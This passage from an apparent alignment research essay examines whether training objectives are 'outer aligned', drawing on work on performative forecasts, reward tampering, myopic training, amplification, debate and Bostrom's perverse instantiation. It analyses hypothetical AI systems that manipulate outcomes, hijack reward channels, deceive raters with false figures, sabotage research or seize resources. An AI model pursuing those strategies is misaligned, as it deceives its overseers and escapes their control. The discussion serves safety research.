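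When the influence is weak, stable and optimal solutions can be close. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. If the chance of heads is 0.7 plus a tenth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 0.5, the stable forecast is about 0.722, which equals the true chance. The optimal forecast is 0.75, which makes the true chance 0.725. They prove that stable and optimal models are close if the loss is strongly convex and neither the loss nor the data respond too sharply to changes. But how close they are depends on the strength of the influence, and the bank's depositors respond strongly.

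It is unclear whether Hubinger's November definition requires performative stability or performative optimality. For reinforcement learning, it requires the optimal policy on the MDP that the model experiences, which corresponds to performative optimality because an MDP includes the effects of actions. For other models, it requires optimal loss on every data point the model ever encounters, which could mean either. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) describes stability as judged in hindsight on the data a model induced, and optimality as "inherently a counterfactual statement" about the data another model would have induced. Hubinger left out inputs that a model merely could encounter because he wanted to avoid a counterfactual, which suggests the stable reading.

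The stable reading is also easier to check. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one whose optimality "cannot be refuted on the basis of the data that it induces". A record of the bank forecasts would show that the predicted event happened half the time after a forecast of 0.5, and one time in ten after a forecast of 0. But the same paper shows that a predictor can actively shape the data and still make predictions that no efficient test can distinguish from the true outcomes, so a good record doesn't mean that a model hasn't influenced those outcomes.

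Stability does not always give one answer, either. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) has a different version of the bank example, in which readers respond to the forecast along a curve and three forecasts are self-consistent: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Retraining leads to 0.1 from any starting forecast below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any above it. Two newspapers with the same loss and the same readers could therefore end up with perfectly accurate forecasters, one of which makes a run nine times as likely as the other. Since the definition requires every optimal model to be aligned, the loss fails even on the honest reading.

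There may also be no self-consistent forecast. Suppose the central bank rescues the bank whenever the published forecast is 0.5 or more, and a run is otherwise certain. A forecast of 0.5 or more then makes the probability of a run 0, and a lower forecast makes it 1, so no forecast is right. "Every right forecaster is aligned" is vacuously true here, as it was for the unlimited paperclip count. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a self-consistent forecast always exists if the outcome probabilities respond continuously to the forecast.

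### Can a better loss restore honesty?

A loss for forecasts is called proper if an honest forecast has the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other forecast does worse. Squared error is strictly proper, and so is $-\log p$, the usual loss for language models. This guarantee assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. The bank forecaster misreports under squared error because that assumption fails. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who stated it explicitly.

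Changing to $-\log p$ makes the best forecasts less extreme but doesn't remove the incentive. A forecast of 0 now risks an infinite loss, so expected loss is lowest at a forecast of about 0.04, where the chance of a run is about 13%, or, by symmetry, at about 0.96. The honest forecast of 0.5 still has the highest expected loss of any forecast between those two.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem can arise for any strictly proper loss. For any forecast strictly between the extremes, there is some pattern of influence under which that forecast is the only honest one but is not optimal. This holds even if the outcome's probability must change by less than the forecast does. They also proved that if the pattern of influence is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, then with probability 1 no forecast strictly between the extremes is both honest and optimal.

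To see why, suppose the forecast $p$ has a weaker influence, so that the chance of a run is $0.1 + 0.4p$ and the honest forecast is 1/6. Lowering the forecast by 0.01 makes it slightly inaccurate, which adds about 0.00004 to the expected loss, but it also makes a run less likely and the outcome more predictable, which reduces the expected loss by about 0.0027. Near the honest forecast, the loss from inaccuracy grows with the square of the misreport, while the reduction from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to the misreport. The reduction is therefore larger for small misreports, unless it is exactly zero. In this example the optimal forecast is 0.

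For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can choose a loss that keeps the optimal forecast as close to honest as they like. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every loss with this guarantee must make the stakes differ enormously from one probability to another, which they compare to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper loss can give the guarantee. In their simulations with five outcomes and 948 random patterns of influence, the optimal forecast averaged 0.10 from the true distribution, measured as the straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had also found that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules that does deter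 it, in a model of two-outcome forecasts that includes audits.

The other remedy that Oesterheld and colleagues discuss changes what counts as optimal. Each update treats the outcome distribution as fixed and improves only the forecast, as monthly retraining does. This removes the forecaster's incentive to manipulate the outcome by choosing among self-consistent forecasts. Which one it reaches depends on arbitrary factors such as its starting point, and the result can still be bad, as the example of the two newspapers shows.

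### Does training look for easier questions?

When Finnveden argued that prediction can be outer aligned, he set aside forecasts that affect what they predict. He wrote that a model might get its lowest loss by making predictions that cause people to make the world as predictable as possible, and that a world in which everybody is dead is quite predictable. In the comments he gave the example of researchers who read GPT-3's output, where some string of text would drive them mad and make them hand over control of the world. If optimal performance means the lowest total loss over the history of the world, it plausibly includes writing that string and then arranging to receive easy questions.

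He therefore proposed defining optimal performance as correctly predicting every word the model is asked to predict. A model that has to give the right answer each time can't use its answers to work against people. This works if each question has one right answer, but not for the bank with three self-consistent forecasts, where a model could choose the most harmful one and still be right.

Finnveden also thought that his version describes what supervised learning actually selects for. Suppose a model's average loss on a normal question is 0.5. A certain label, X, is always wrong and gives a loss of 1, but afterwards the training procedure supplies ten easy questions with a loss of 0.1 each. Answering X and then the easy questions gives a total loss of 2 over eleven questions, while answering eleven normal questions gives 5.5. The model would get the lowest total by answering X once, getting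 the ten easy questions right, and answering X again only when they run out. But gradient descent adjusts the model after each answer according to the loss on that answer, so each time the model answers X, it becomes less likely to do so again. Finnveden expected the model to learn to avoid X in the long run. He thought that a reinforcement-learning robot, by contrast, would have an incentive to control its future challenges.

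Shah tentatively agreed about plain gradient descent, adding that he wouldn't be surprised to be totally wrong. But he thought the opposite could happen if developers wrapped the training in an outer loop that tunes hyperparameters such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. An outer loop compares whole stretches of training, and a model that used X during a stretch would look better than one that didn't.

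Krueger and colleagues built small tests in which a model can change its own data or reward. In their supervised test, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction, ignoring any effect on later data, is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other stops varying at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the other number's variance from the next one, so it lowers the total whenever that variance is larger than about 0.25. In their reinforcement-learning test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating earns half a point less now but one point more at the next step. The researchers set the agent's objective to count only the present step, so they wanted it to defect.

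Models trained with ordinary gradient methods nearly always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed present performance to get easier conditions later, even though the loss and the rewards had not changed.

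Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, cooperated even without an outer loop. It did so 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although it was set to ignore future rewards. The researchers attribute this to correlation: a learner that cooperates now has usually just cooperated, so its current cooperation tends to be followed by the good rewards that its earlier cooperation produced.

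Rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that any reward one learner gave up benefited a different learner, mostly suppressed the behaviour in the two small tests. It did not work in a simulated news service, where articles altered readers' interests and drove some readers away. In that simulation, population-based training produced more accurate recommendations and larger changes in the audience. Among recommenders with accuracy above 60%, it also changed the audience more at the same level of accuracy.

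The researchers built the opportunity for manipulation into these toy environments. The results still make Hubinger's definition harder to apply, because he designed it to judge a loss separately from the training method. With the same loss, one training method led to the best answer at each step and another led towards the lowest total loss. Anyone judging the loss alone has to decide which of these counts as optimal, because the loss doesn't determine it.

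### When the reward is part of the world

In reinforcement learning, an agent's actions are supposed to influence what happens next, but they may also influence the reward itself. Ngo has argued that when developers implement a reward in the world, the best policy is nearly always to take control of the channel that delivers it or to manipulate the people who give the ratings. If so, almost every reward function fails Hubinger's test, however well its designers chose it.

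Suppose the factory's control system receives 1 point for each day on which a register shows that it filled the order. Honest work succeeds on 99% of days. The system could instead spend one day breaking into the register, scoring nothing that day, and then record a success every day afterwards. Over $T$ days, honest work scores $0.99T$ on average and the break-in scores $T - 1$, so the break-in scores higher if $T$ is more than 100. With a discount factor $\gamma$ and no end date, it scores higher if $\gamma$ is more than 0.99.

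"Nearly always" therefore holds only if the honest policy falls short of the maximum by enough to justify the effort of breaking in, and the agent can keep control of the channel. If the owner has a 1% chance of catching the attempt and shutting the system down for good, the break-in is never worthwhile in this example, however long the horizon. But an optimal policy would use the safest possible break-in, so the owner would need a 1% chance of catching even that one.

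Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, reach a similar conclusion about agents that must learn their goal from rewards. Suppose the owner inspects the clips each evening and types in a score. The agent could hypothesize that its goal is to satisfy the owner, or that its goal is to have a high number arrive. As long as the owner scores honestly, both hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. If the agent sends itself a high number, it receives a high reward, as the second hypothesis predicts. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute that hypothesis, so the agent has a reason to take control of how its reward is provided.

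Their argument rests on several assumptions:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about its environment.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, and understands the costs and benefits of learning more.
- It has no strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that the goal is the signal itself.
- Testing the two hypotheses against each other costs it little.
- Its range of actions is rich enough for an intervention to be possible.
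- It can probably beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* observes that the fifth assumption doesn't hold for simple systems with few actions. Access to the internet would give an advanced system many more. The third assumption concerns what a learner would come to believe, which developers might be able to influence. But an optimal policy for the recorded reward doesn't have to form beliefs about its goal, because it is defined as the policy that gets the highest recorded reward. Ngo's claim therefore needs only something like the last two assumptions and a long enough horizon. This doesn't settle whether trained models in fact seek reward.

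One reply is to apply the definition to the function the designers intended, not to the signal a machine records. If the intended function gives 1 point for each day on which the order is actually filled, breaking into the register earns nothing. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose a related principle for building agents, called current-RF optimization. The agent judges possible futures by the reward function it has now. If that function rewards paperclips, rewriting it to give a million points for idleness would produce no more paperclips, so the agent has no reason to rewrite it. This deals with changes to the reward function but not with false inputs, such as a picture of full boxes placed in front of the camera, which need a further safeguard.

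Without this reply, almost every reward would automatically fail the definition. But developers can only train on rewards that some person or machine has recorded, so the definition would now apply to numbers that the agent may never have received, as with Alice's reward for lava. The intended function is also hard to state when the reward comes from human ratings. It would have to be something like the rating people would give if nobody had manipulated them, and someone would have to decide which kinds of persuasion count as manipulation.

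### Training on short horizons

Another reply is to use myopic training, which rewards each action only for what happens at the next step. This amounts to a discount factor of 0. Breaking into the register forfeits a day's reward and brings benefits only afterwards, so a controller with a one-day horizon would never do it.

However, a short horizon doesn't help when an output affects its own score. The bank forecaster makes a single prediction and still does best by announcing 0 or 1. Likewise, an answer that deceives its rater can raise its score at once. A short horizon stops a model from gaining by changing later questions, but to stop it from gaining by changing the correct answer to the current question, the definition must also treat that answer as fixed, as performative stability does.

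Ngo doubts that short horizons remove the danger even over longer periods. A useful agent has to do things whose benefits come later, so a supervisor who scores each action at once must estimate its long-term value. Let $M(s,a)$ be the supervisor's approval of action $a$ in state $s$. Ngo pointed out that an ordinary long-horizon agent would rank actions in exactly the same way if it received the reward

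$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a'),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In that sense every myopic objective has a far-sighted twin with the same optimal policy. A commenter noted that this fails if rewards may depend only on states and not on actions. Ngo himself limited the equivalence to agents that can't influence their training. If one of them can inflate the reward at certain steps, a far-sighted agent has an incentive to steer towards those steps and a myopic agent doesn't, though he thought agents unlikely to stumble on such tampering in training unless they already wanted to tamper.

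He was more worried about manipulation, and gave the example of an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts how the rest of the book will go. The predicted propaganda influences the supervisor, who then approves the paragraph more highly. Ngo argued that a supervisor who can't predict the book in that much detail also can't reward other plans that depend on such detail, such as a plan for building a rocket.

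Shah replied that small errors matter less in approval than in reward. A slightly wrong reward can make a catastrophic plan optimal, but a supervisor who sees an agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries will disapprove, however many berries that would bring. He cited an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles because the game's automatic reward favoured it, and said no human would have approved of those moves. His answer assumes that the supervisor is more capable than the agent. Shah accepted that a supervisor who isn't more capable would probably have to judge actions by their consequences, and that short horizons would then offer little or no advantage.

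In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo called myopia the most obvious example of research that redirects optimisation pressure without stopping it. He argued that if a system is highly competent, something in its training must have pushed it towards achieving things over long periods, even if it is nominally myopic. This doesn't show that a short-horizon objective must have a harmful optimum, since an objective that rewards only doing nothing has a harmless one. Shah was more willing to call a short-horizon loss aligned at optimum if it also gave the system an incentive to do the job its designers built it for.

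## Which training methods pass the test, and does the argument of Superintelligence show that none can?

Shah's condition that a loss should also reward the intended job matters because a useless loss can pass Hubinger's test. Developers also want a scalable objective, one they can keep training on as models grow more capable. Human ratings of each answer may work well as an objective until a model learns to fool the rater. Hubinger expected an objective with an aligned optimum to be less prone to this kind of failure.

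### Rewarding the right action

In a finite MDP, some objective always passes, provided that at least one deterministic policy is aligned. Call that policy $\pi_g$ and set

$$R(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi_g(s),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Following $\pi_g$ earns 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, and no policy can earn more. If $\gamma > 0$, a policy with any chance of departing from $\pi_g$ earns less. So every optimal policy acts as $\pi_g$ does in every state it can reach, and the reward is outer aligned.

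But designers have to know the right action in every state before they can write this reward. If they knew that, they could program $\pi_g$ directly, without training. The construction refutes the claim that no objective can pass, but it doesn't help anyone find one for a task they can't already do.

It also requires a deterministic policy. Suppose an inspector should choose at random each day which of two machines to check, so that nobody can prepare for the visit. If the reward depends only on the present state and action, choosing at random is optimal only when both choices earn the same. Checking the same machine every day is then optimal too, so no such reward can rule it out.

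*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward, which may seem to contradict the construction. A Markov reward depends on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, but not on earlier history. In one of the paper's definitions, a task is a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses it if exactly those policies are optimal.

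Suppose a robot locks up a warehouse each night, visiting the front door and then the back. The owner wants exactly one door locked and doesn't mind which. The robot's state is the door it is at, so it can't remember what it did at the other. Let $f_1$ and $f_0$ be the rewards for locking the front door and leaving it open, and $b_1$ and $b_0$ the same for the back, with any discount already included. Then

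$$(f_1 + b_0) + (f_0 + b_1) = (f_1 + b_1) + (f_0 + b_0).$$

The left side adds the totals for the two acceptable policies, and the right side adds the totals for locking both doors and for locking neither. If both acceptable policies earn the maximum, the other two must earn it as well. So no Markov reward makes exactly the two acceptable policies optimal.

Hubinger's test is less demanding because it requires only that every optimal policy be acceptable. Some acceptable policies can be suboptimal, so the owner can pick one of the two, say front locked and back open, and reward only that.

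Another of their examples is a task whose only acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one in a state that neither ever reaches, so the two must have the same value. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses this example and treats preferences between policies as preferences between the outcomes they produce, which are identical here. The tie is harmless under Hubinger's November definition, because that definition covers only what the model encounters.

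Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists. They tested it on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways, and chose two very cautious policies as acceptable. With the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, a learner found a slightly different policy. With the algorithm's reward, it found one of the two. But the algorithm needs the acceptable policies and a full description of the environment as inputs, so it has the same limitation as the construction above.

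### A chatbot that never answers

Suppose a chatbot's loss is the number of words it writes. The only optimal chatbot is silent, so if silence does no harm, this loss is outer aligned.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, rejects doing nothing as a proposal because it is safe but helps nobody. He therefore assesses each proposal on outer alignment, inner alignment, and two kinds of competitiveness: whether a leading team could use the training method without losing its lead, and whether the resulting system could do the jobs people want done. But doing nothing isn't safe in every job, since a railway-crossing controller that does nothing leaves the barrier up when a train comes.

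Wei Dai, who writes on AI alignment, made a similar point about HCH, the idealised tree of humans. If the people in the tree have instructions to answer only simple arithmetic questions, HCH is trivially aligned. Dai concluded that calling HCH aligned means little unless one also states a level of competence. Hubinger accepted the point and restated his view to say that an HCH made of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than misaligned.

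### Imitating a person who can consult the model

Hubinger's favoured candidate in January 2020 was imitative amplification. Let $M$ be a model, and let $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ be a person who answers questions with $M$'s help. Developers train $M$ to give the answers that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ would give. As $M$ improves, the person consulting it gives better answers, and the developers train $M$ again to match them.

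For example, suppose a person can add only two numbers at a time, and the first model knows nothing. After one round, the model can add two numbers. A person consulting it can split four numbers into two pairs, ask about each pair and add the answers, so the next model learns to add four. After ten rounds, the model can add 1,024 numbers. Repeating this forever with perfect imitation would produce HCH, which can add a list of any length. Hubinger notes that reaching this limit requires unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

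He preferred this method to its rivals because its optimum is known. People can reason about a tree of humans by asking what each person in it would do. They can also instruct those people, for instance, not to carry out the steps of an arbitrary computer program, which might do something that none of them understands.

The honest mistakes allowed under Hubinger's definition could be very common. If the person slips on one addition in a hundred, the chance of getting all 1,023 additions right is about 1 in 29,000, so HCH's answer would almost always be wrong. Having several people answer each question and compare results would help with slips, but not with mistakes they all make.

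Several commenters doubted that a tree of well-meaning people is safe. One pointed out that human society is also made of people, yet often does things that no single intelligent person would choose. Others worried about an input that corrupts whoever reads it, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat. The first person corrupted could pass it on to others in the tree. Careful instructions might prevent this, but they might also stop HCH from solving hard problems. Hubinger replied that failing to solve hard problems is a matter of competitiveness, not alignment. That is correct under his definition, but developers need a single set of instructions that makes HCH both aligned and competitive.

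Another commenter reported that Paul Christiano had a different concern, that the person consulting the model may become too capable for the model to imitate. The closest available imitation could then be a bad one, unless the measure of closeness is sophisticated. The objection applies when developers compare only the models they can build, because HCH is then not among them, and knowing that HCH is aligned gives no information about the best remaining model.

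### Approval in place of imitation

In approval-based amplification, the person consulting the model rates its answers, and the developers train it to get high ratings. Suppose the factory owner asks the model whether the boiler will last the winter. The boiler has a cracked valve that the model can detect but the owner would miss.

| Answer | Distance from the person's own answer | Approval out of 10 |
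|---|---|---|
| "Probably", an honest mistake | 0 | 6 |
| "No, the valve is cracked", which is true | 1 | 8 |
| "Certainly", with a page of impressive false figures | 1 | 9 |

The honest mistake is optimal under imitation, but approval fails as an objective because it makes the false figures optimal. If the person could tell that the figures were false and gave them a 2, the true answer would be optimal, and approval would produce a better answer than imitation. Approval is attractive because people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have produced.

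Hubinger thought people's approval was very likely to be open to this sort of gaming. He also pointed out that the person giving the rating relies on a model that was itself trained to win approval, so the optimum isn't simply the answer HCH would approve of most. The result is a tree in which humans alternate with approval-seeking models, and an error in a lower layer can affect the ratings above it. Hubinger was sceptical that asking people to write their own answer first and then rate how close the model came would turn approval back into imitation, because seeing the model's answer could change how people think about the rating.

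The difference between the two methods may be smaller than he suggested. A commenter argued that the people in HCH can search for the answer that would win the most approval, which brings the problem back unless their instructions forbid it. Developers can also restrict approval-based training, for example by automatically discarding every answer outside a class they know to be safe. The commenter still expected imitation to be safer on problems that people can solve without such a search, and would use approval only when imitation wasn't enough.

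### Is it safe to copy people?

The case for imitation doesn't depend on amplification. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter observe that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. They conclude that being indistinguishable from a human is a fundamentally safe target for training.

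This argument is persuasive if the standard is that the system doesn't cause extinction, but it doesn't show that the system would meet a higher standard. People lie, steal and roll through stop signs, and a perfect imitator would do these things as often as they do. The argument is also stronger for a single person than for HCH, because nobody has observed how a tree of millions of consultations behaves, or how a million fast copies of one person behave when they work together.

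Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper replies to arguments that such a system might miss the target. One, which they attribute to Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choosing what to think about. A part of the system that makes these choices in order to predict well might realise that it could predict better with the world's resources, and try to seize them. Cohen and Hutter answer that this part would have no reason to believe it could affect the world. Its choices have only ever changed a computation, so the simplest account of their effects includes only that computation. An account in which they also change the outside world needs extra assumptions that no past observation supports. Cohen and Hutter also reject the argument from universal priors.

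These replies are about what a learner would come to believe, so they are relevant to whether training reaches the target rather than to what the target is. If an optimal imitator is allowed to use every channel, including hardware faults, it could in principle take control of people to make them easier to imitate. So whether imitation passes the test still depends on whether "optimal" means giving the right answer each time or having the lowest total loss.

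Scientific work raises the same issue. Shah pointed out that if the loss is "do the best possible science", the literally optimal system would take over the world to get computers, robots and laboratories. Finnveden replied that some set-ups avoid this, such as those resembling AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. If the loss is the distance between the predicted and true positions of a protein's atoms, and the system only gives answers, the optimal answer is the true shape. If the reward is instead the number of shapes the system works out by the end of the year, it gains from every extra computer it acquires. Shah agreed that safe set-ups probably exist, perhaps ones that combine short horizons with a simulated world. But he thought they might give up much of the benefit, and that "optimal performance" would be hard to define without going into many details of the set-up.

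### What optimal play in a debate looks like

In AI safety via debate, two systems argue about a question and a human judge decides who wins. Debate is supposed to improve on plain approval because an opponent can expose a misleading argument. Hubinger worried that false claims can be easier to argue for than true ones, and that it is very hard to tell whether every optimal debater is aligned because nobody knows what optimal play would look like.

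Computer scientists had already proved that if debaters play optimally, a judge with only modest computing power can decide even some questions whose proofs would take exponentially long to check. The result depends on the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and can cross-examine each other. They break the question into smaller claims and narrow the dispute until the judge can settle a single small point.

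With realistic debaters, this method can fail because of obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the smaller numbers into ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Both sides can quickly establish that a factor exists, but neither can find it, so the honest side can't say which claim is false. Unlimited computing power removes the problem, since the honest side can factor the number. If "optimal" means the best of all functions, as in the January formula, obfuscated arguments don't arise, but the optimum is very far from anything developers could train.

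*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules to deal with this. A prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, gives each subclaim a probability of being true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. The process repeats on that subclaim until a human judges the last one. If Bob gave that last claim a probability of 0.9 and the human finds it false, Alice gains 0.9 if she said "too high" and loses 0.9 if she said "too low".

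If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody can tell which, Bob can give each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his error is only 0.1. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error shrinks to 0.01, so she can't benefit from a flaw that she can't find herself.

The main result needs two assumptions. The first is that Alice can use a strategy that correctly answers every subclaim in some breakdown of the argument. The second is stability, meaning that if each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion must change with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some fixed number $\rho$. For example, suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. Reversing that conclusion requires a quarter of the favourable studies to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion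 needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, $\rho$ is 10. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the original theorem's definition of stability.

Suppose the argument has $d$ levels. Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, which game theorists call a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if each assumption holds with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, and both players are close enough to their best payoffs, then in every such equilibrium

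$$\Pr[\text{Alice's answer is correct}] > 1 - 5\varepsilon.$$

The word "every" makes this the kind of statement Hubinger's test requires, though it concerns an equilibrium between two players rather than the minimum of one loss. But the conditions are strict. For 95% accuracy with $\rho = 4$ and three levels, each assumption may fail on only about 4 questions in 100,000, and the players must be within about 0.00004 of their best payoffs. With ten levels, both limits fall to about 2 in a billion. Under the theorem, Bob may also use more computing power than Alice, by a multiple that grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level and with the number of levels. The multiple also rises with the length of the question and the accuracy wanted.

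If an argument isn't stable, Alice loses even if she is right. This makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because a Bob with enough computing power can still prevent a dishonest Alice from gaining on average.

The theorem answers part of Hubinger's second doubt by showing that the answers at equilibrium are usually right, but it doesn't address the first. It covers only questions for which some step-by-step argument for the right answer would satisfy the human judge and no such argument for the wrong answer would. It therefore doesn't apply if a false claim can have an argument that convinces the judge at every step.

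### From equilibrium to a safety case

Researchers mostly at the UK AI Security Institute have worked out what else a developer would need to show. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The system works in a sealed data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper. The developer would have to defend four claims:

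1. Training has brought the system close to an equilibrium of the debate game.
2. Near any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. Errors at that rate can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

Only the second claim resembles outer alignment, and it allows some errors, whereas Hubinger's November definition requires optimal performance on every data point. Because errors are allowed, the developer also needs the fourth claim. If the system takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, it makes ten mistakes. Buhl and colleagues assume that each mistake is as harmful as it could be, so the developer must show that no ten actions in that data centre could cause a disaster. This might be possible for a sealed system, but would be much harder for one that controls a power grid.

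They argue for the second claim by comparing debate with an ideal but impractical procedure in which people judge every possible argument and counterargument. Even this procedure might get things wrong. Experienced researchers may know that a plan is bad without being able to prove it step by step. A debater could also use a word in different senses in two successive subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim wouldn't notice. They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts to secure.

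For the first claim, developers would need evidence that the system isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence. Buhl and colleagues don't think a strong case is possible today, though they are hopeful about future work.

### Smiles, electrodes and paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument that specified goals have bad optima. He called one type of failure perverse instantiation, in which an AI satisfies its goal in a way that the programmers never had in mind and would hate. An AI asked to make people smile paralyses their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls those muscles. An AI asked to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains.

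Modest goals can also go wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, a post from a reading group on the book, gives the example of an agent that wants only ten paperclips. After making them, it can always become slightly more certain that there are ten, and it always values this more than stopping. A penalty for effort would give it a reason to stop. Suppose success earns 1 point, each check carries a penalty of 0.001 points, and the agent starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, which each check halves. The first three checks are worth making, but the fourth adds only about 0.0006 points to the expected score, so the optimal agent stops after three.

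Another option is to let the agent stop once it is 95% sure. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports Bostrom's reply that nothing guarantees the agent would reach 95% in a way people find natural. In Hubinger's terms, if every policy that reaches 95% gets the full score, all of them are optimal, including the destructive ones. The factory owner's second loss, the distance from the order, failed for the same reason.

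These examples show that many harmless-sounding goals have terrible optima, and that forbidding one bad method often leaves another. They don't show that every objective has a terrible optimum, and the reward for the right action is a proven exception in a finite MDP. One commenter in the reading group proposed a counterexample in ordinary language: make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or preventing the world from going on as usual. Any perverse way of doing this would break the instruction. The counterexample seems right about the English sentence, but a designer would still have to turn "going on as usual" into a score.

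IEET also quotes a more general argument from Yudkowsky. He argues that only a tiny share of possible goal systems are compatible with human interests, and that one that is 90% right isn't 90% as good, just as dialling nine of the ten digits of a phone number correctly doesn't reach someone 90% similar. This makes guessing hopeless, but people dial ten-digit numbers correctly every day because they know them, so the rarity of good objectives matters less than whether designers have a way to find one.

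Bostrom didn't conclude that the problem was unsolvable, but he thought writing out human values in full was far too difficult, so he turned to indirect methods. In value learning, the AI's goal is to satisfy certain human values, which it has to work out from evidence. Indirect normativity leaves more to the AI by specifying only a process for finding the right standard, such as working out what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Both could in principle pass Hubinger's test. But the designers would have to state correctly what counts as evidence of a value or as better thinking, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result shows that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine what people value.

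Bostrom wrote that the AI "may indeed understand that this is not what we meant" but would still pursue the goal in its code, although people sometimes take him to mean that it would misunderstand its instructions. Ngo's main worry is also a system that understands people's intentions but doesn't share them. In Bostrom's examples the programmers wrote the wrong goal, but a system could also acquire one through a failure of inner alignment, which a test of the objective can't detect.

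Part of Bostrom's argument is out of date. In 2014, programmers had no way to express a concept such as happiness in code. In a later debate about the passage, one writer pointed out that language models now acquire detailed representations of such concepts before they are anywhere near superintelligent, so developers can use them in an objective. The writer thought this made the problem tricky rather than practically impossible, but warned that simply training a system to maximise such a model's score would still give bad results.

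### Does any known objective pass?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, gives a reason for that warning in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*. Suppose the objective is the number of diamonds that an extremely intelligent person expects a plan to produce. The set of possible plans is enormous, and some will get a high estimate for reasons unrelated to diamonds. An agent that searches for the highest estimate will look for those plans. Turner is 95% confident that objectives for real-world tasks have flaws of this kind.

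Turner also claims that no outer-aligned objective is known for any real-world task. Failing to find one for human values would be unsurprising, since they are complicated, but researchers haven't found one for making diamonds either, or even for copying a single strawberry and then doing nothing else. If the difficulty came from the complexity of the goal, the strawberry task should have been easy. He takes this as evidence against dividing alignment into outer and inner problems at all.

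He means only that nobody can currently design an agent whose highest-scoring plan for acting in the real world is both what people wanted and one they couldn't have specified themselves. The second condition excludes the reward for the right action and the loss for silence. The claim also covers only plans for acting in the world, so it doesn't apply to a system that just reports the shape of a protein, at least if that system can't act through side channels. And it is about what researchers have found so far, so it doesn't show that no objective could produce such a plan.

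Imitative amplification is the most serious candidate for a counterexample. The second condition excludes the answers of a model that imitates a single human, because people could have written them themselves. HCH might produce answers that no individual could, but nobody has shown that those answers would be what people wanted.

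## Why judge a loss by an optimum that training does not reach?

Nobody could train a model all the way to HCH, so even a proof that HCH is aligned would be about a model that nobody will ever have. The same is true of most optimal models. Hubinger conceded in January 2020 that practical training never reaches perfect loss, so he needed a reason to care about models with perfect loss.

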